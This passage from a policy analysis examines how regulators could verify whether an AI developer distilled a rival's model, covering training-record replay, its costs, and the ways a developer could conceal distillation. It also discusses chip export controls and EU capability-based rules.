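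Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, focused on whether the developer had used the data it listed. Their verifier replays parts of the run and checks that each checkpoint shows unusually strong memorization of the data recorded just before it. The training-order test relies on the same effect. They also restrict the developer's choice of starting weights and data order, so that a forger can't search for convenient ones. Their prototype caught all the attacks then known from research on proof of learning.

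These methods can verify which text a developer trained on, but not who wrote it. If a developer lists Claude's answers as the work of human contractors, the replay will succeed even though the label is false. The record still helps the auditor, who can search the listed data for answers in the teacher owner's logs instead of looking for faint traces in the model's behaviour. If the answers were paraphrased, the auditor would also need the contractors' drafts, invoices or other evidence of where the text came from.

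### Cost and confidentiality

Restarting training exactly requires a checkpoint that includes the running averages the training software keeps for each weight. At about 12 bytes per parameter, one checkpoint of the example model takes up 384 gigabytes, and 1,500 take up 576 terabytes. A company that can afford the training run can probably afford this storage.

The cost of replay depends on which parts of the run the verifier checks. If the checkpoints divide the run into 1,500 equal stretches, the distillation occupies about one of them. A verifier who replays a random 1% of the run, for roughly $49,000, has only about a 1% chance of including the distillation. Replaying all the fine-tuning covers all of the distillation and costs $3,200. The verifier should therefore replay everything after general training and sample the rest. If the developer had falsified the data for 1% of the stretches,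 the verifier would need to replay about 270 random stretches, for nearly $0.9 million, to have a 95% chance of finding a falsified one.

Confidentiality may be a bigger obstacle than cost, because the verifier needs the data, the training code and the weights. An independent auditor could do the verification on the developer's premises. In principle, the developer could also supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation was done correctly without revealing anything else about it. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) reports a prover time of about 15 minutes per training step for an image network with 10 million parameters. The example model has 3,200 times as many parameters, and training it would take a huge number of much larger steps, so such proofs are far from practical for it.

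### Training that the record leaves out

A training record can be genuine and still omit the distillation. The developer might start the recorded run from weights already trained on the teacher's answers. Checking that the starting weights are random would catch this. The developer might also fine-tune the model after the last recorded checkpoint. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can compare their hash with that of the final checkpoint, but with a commercial service the auditor has to inspect what runs on the servers.

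An intermediate model is much harder to rule out. The developer could distill the teacher into a model that it never releases, then use that model to generate training data for the one it does release. The released model's training record would be accurate, and the synthetic data would appear to come from the developer's own model. The auditor would need a similar record for every model that supplied data, directly or indirectly, which could mean following long chains like those Adhikesaven and colleagues traced.

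Another approach is to account for the developer's chips. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips in data centres regularly save traces of the weights they are training, so that inspectors could match each trace to a declared run. This might expose a large secret training run, but a distillation run is too small to show up in total compute. The Commission, for instance, allows developers an error of 30% in their compute estimates, which for the example model is about 450 times the compute of the fine-tuning.

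It is therefore easier for a developer to prove that it trained a base model from scratch, as Upstage did, than to prove that it never used a teacher model. To prove the latter, the developer would have to account for all of its training text and every model that supplied any of it.

### Chip export controls

American limits on chip sales to China, like compute thresholds, rest on the assumption that a developer needs a great deal of compute to build a leading model. In a May 2026 policy essay, Anthropic calls access to chips the most important ingredient of AI development. It argues that Chinese laboratories have stayed close to American ones only through talent, loopholes in the export controls and large-scale distillation. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, also presents distillation as a response to China's growing deficit in computing power.

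On this view, distillation lets a laboratory benefit from computing it could not have bought. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from IAPS, another think tank, cites an estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic have spent over $18 billion on computing for research and development since 2024. It also reports doubts about how much a distiller gains, because a teacher's answers can interact unpredictably with the student's earlier training and distillation may not help with reinforcement learning.

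In a second paper on the same subject, IAPS stresses that distillers still need advanced chips, which let them collect more answers and make better use of them. It therefore wants officials to treat distillation as connected to export controls and to the renting of American chips in data centres outside China. The worked example supports the claim that distillers need chips, since more than 99.9% of the student's training compute went into its general training.

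However, the distiller doesn't have to use that compute itself. It can download an open-weight model and do only the fine-tuning, as DeepSeek did for R1's small students. A strong student needs a strong base model, but export controls restrict a laboratory's own chips and don't affect weights that are already public. The argument that compute still matters therefore applies much more strongly to a laboratory that wants to build a model larger than any it can download.

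An article in Lawfare argues that three years of chip controls failed to open a lasting gap, and that Chinese models are now at or near the frontier at a fraction of the cost. Just Security puts the average Chinese lag since 2023 at about seven months and attributes it partly to America's advantage in compute. The size of the gap can't show whether the controls worked, because nobody knows how large it would have been without them. A narrowing gap would be consistent with distillation having undermined the controls, but also with Chinese developers having found more efficient methods of their own.

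Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) recommends combining compute thresholds with limits on who can query advanced models and at what scale, and with checks on who uses the models through the cloud. This combination would be harder to evade than a single control, but only the query limits directly address distillation.

### Rules based on measured capability

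A regulator could avoid the question of a model's origin by testing what the model can do. Under the AI Act, the Commission can already designate a model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, however little compute its developer used. A distilled model could therefore qualify without any proof of which model it was distilled from.

The Commission has been slow to develop this route. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had given the criteria for designation a lower priority for the year. Capability tests also have weaknesses. They come late, the developer may have trained on the test questions, and a model's score can depend on how long it is allowed to work on each problem. A compute threshold can still give regulators an early indication of which models to test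 first, provided they also test models below it that perform surprisingly well.

There is also pressure to change the threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote that tens of models were likely to pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany have pushed for a higher figure to spare local companies. A higher threshold would limit the category to the largest models, but a student could then be more capable and still fall below it.

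### If the gain came from independent progress

Suppose a new model trained with 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP performs as well as older models that needed ten times as much compute. If the whole gain came from a teacher's answers, better control of access to the teacher should slow the developer down. Developers without a teacher would still need the larger amount of compute, so the compute threshold would still work for them.

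If the gain came from better training methods, identity checks and hiding reasoning traces would not prevent another. Other developers could make the same discovery, and a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP could now do what used to take 10²⁶. To keep covering models of the same ability, regulators would have to lower the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴. Export controls would also hold back less capability, since developers could train a more capable model with the same chips. A government that mistakenly blamed distillation might tighten access to American models and not get the slowdown it expected.

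The case for safety duties doesn't depend on how a model got its abilities. A model that can break into a computer network is equally dangerous whether it learned the skill from Claude or from a new training method its developers found, so regulators needn't wait for the dispute over its origin to end before testing it.

Both causes may contribute. A tenfold gain could be a factor of two from better methods and a factor of five from a teacher. Training records could help separate them. A verifier with the last checkpoint before fine-tuning could repeat that stage, replacing the disputed answers with the same amount of text from another source, and compare the new model's abilities with the original's. For the example model, each repetition would cost about $3,200, so the verifier could try several replacements, including human solutions and answers from a model whose owner permits distillation.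 If the ability survived every replacement, the disputed answers probably weren't essential to it, even if the developer had no right to use them. If the teacher's text had also entered the general training data, the verifier would have to repeat that training too, at about $4.9 million each time.
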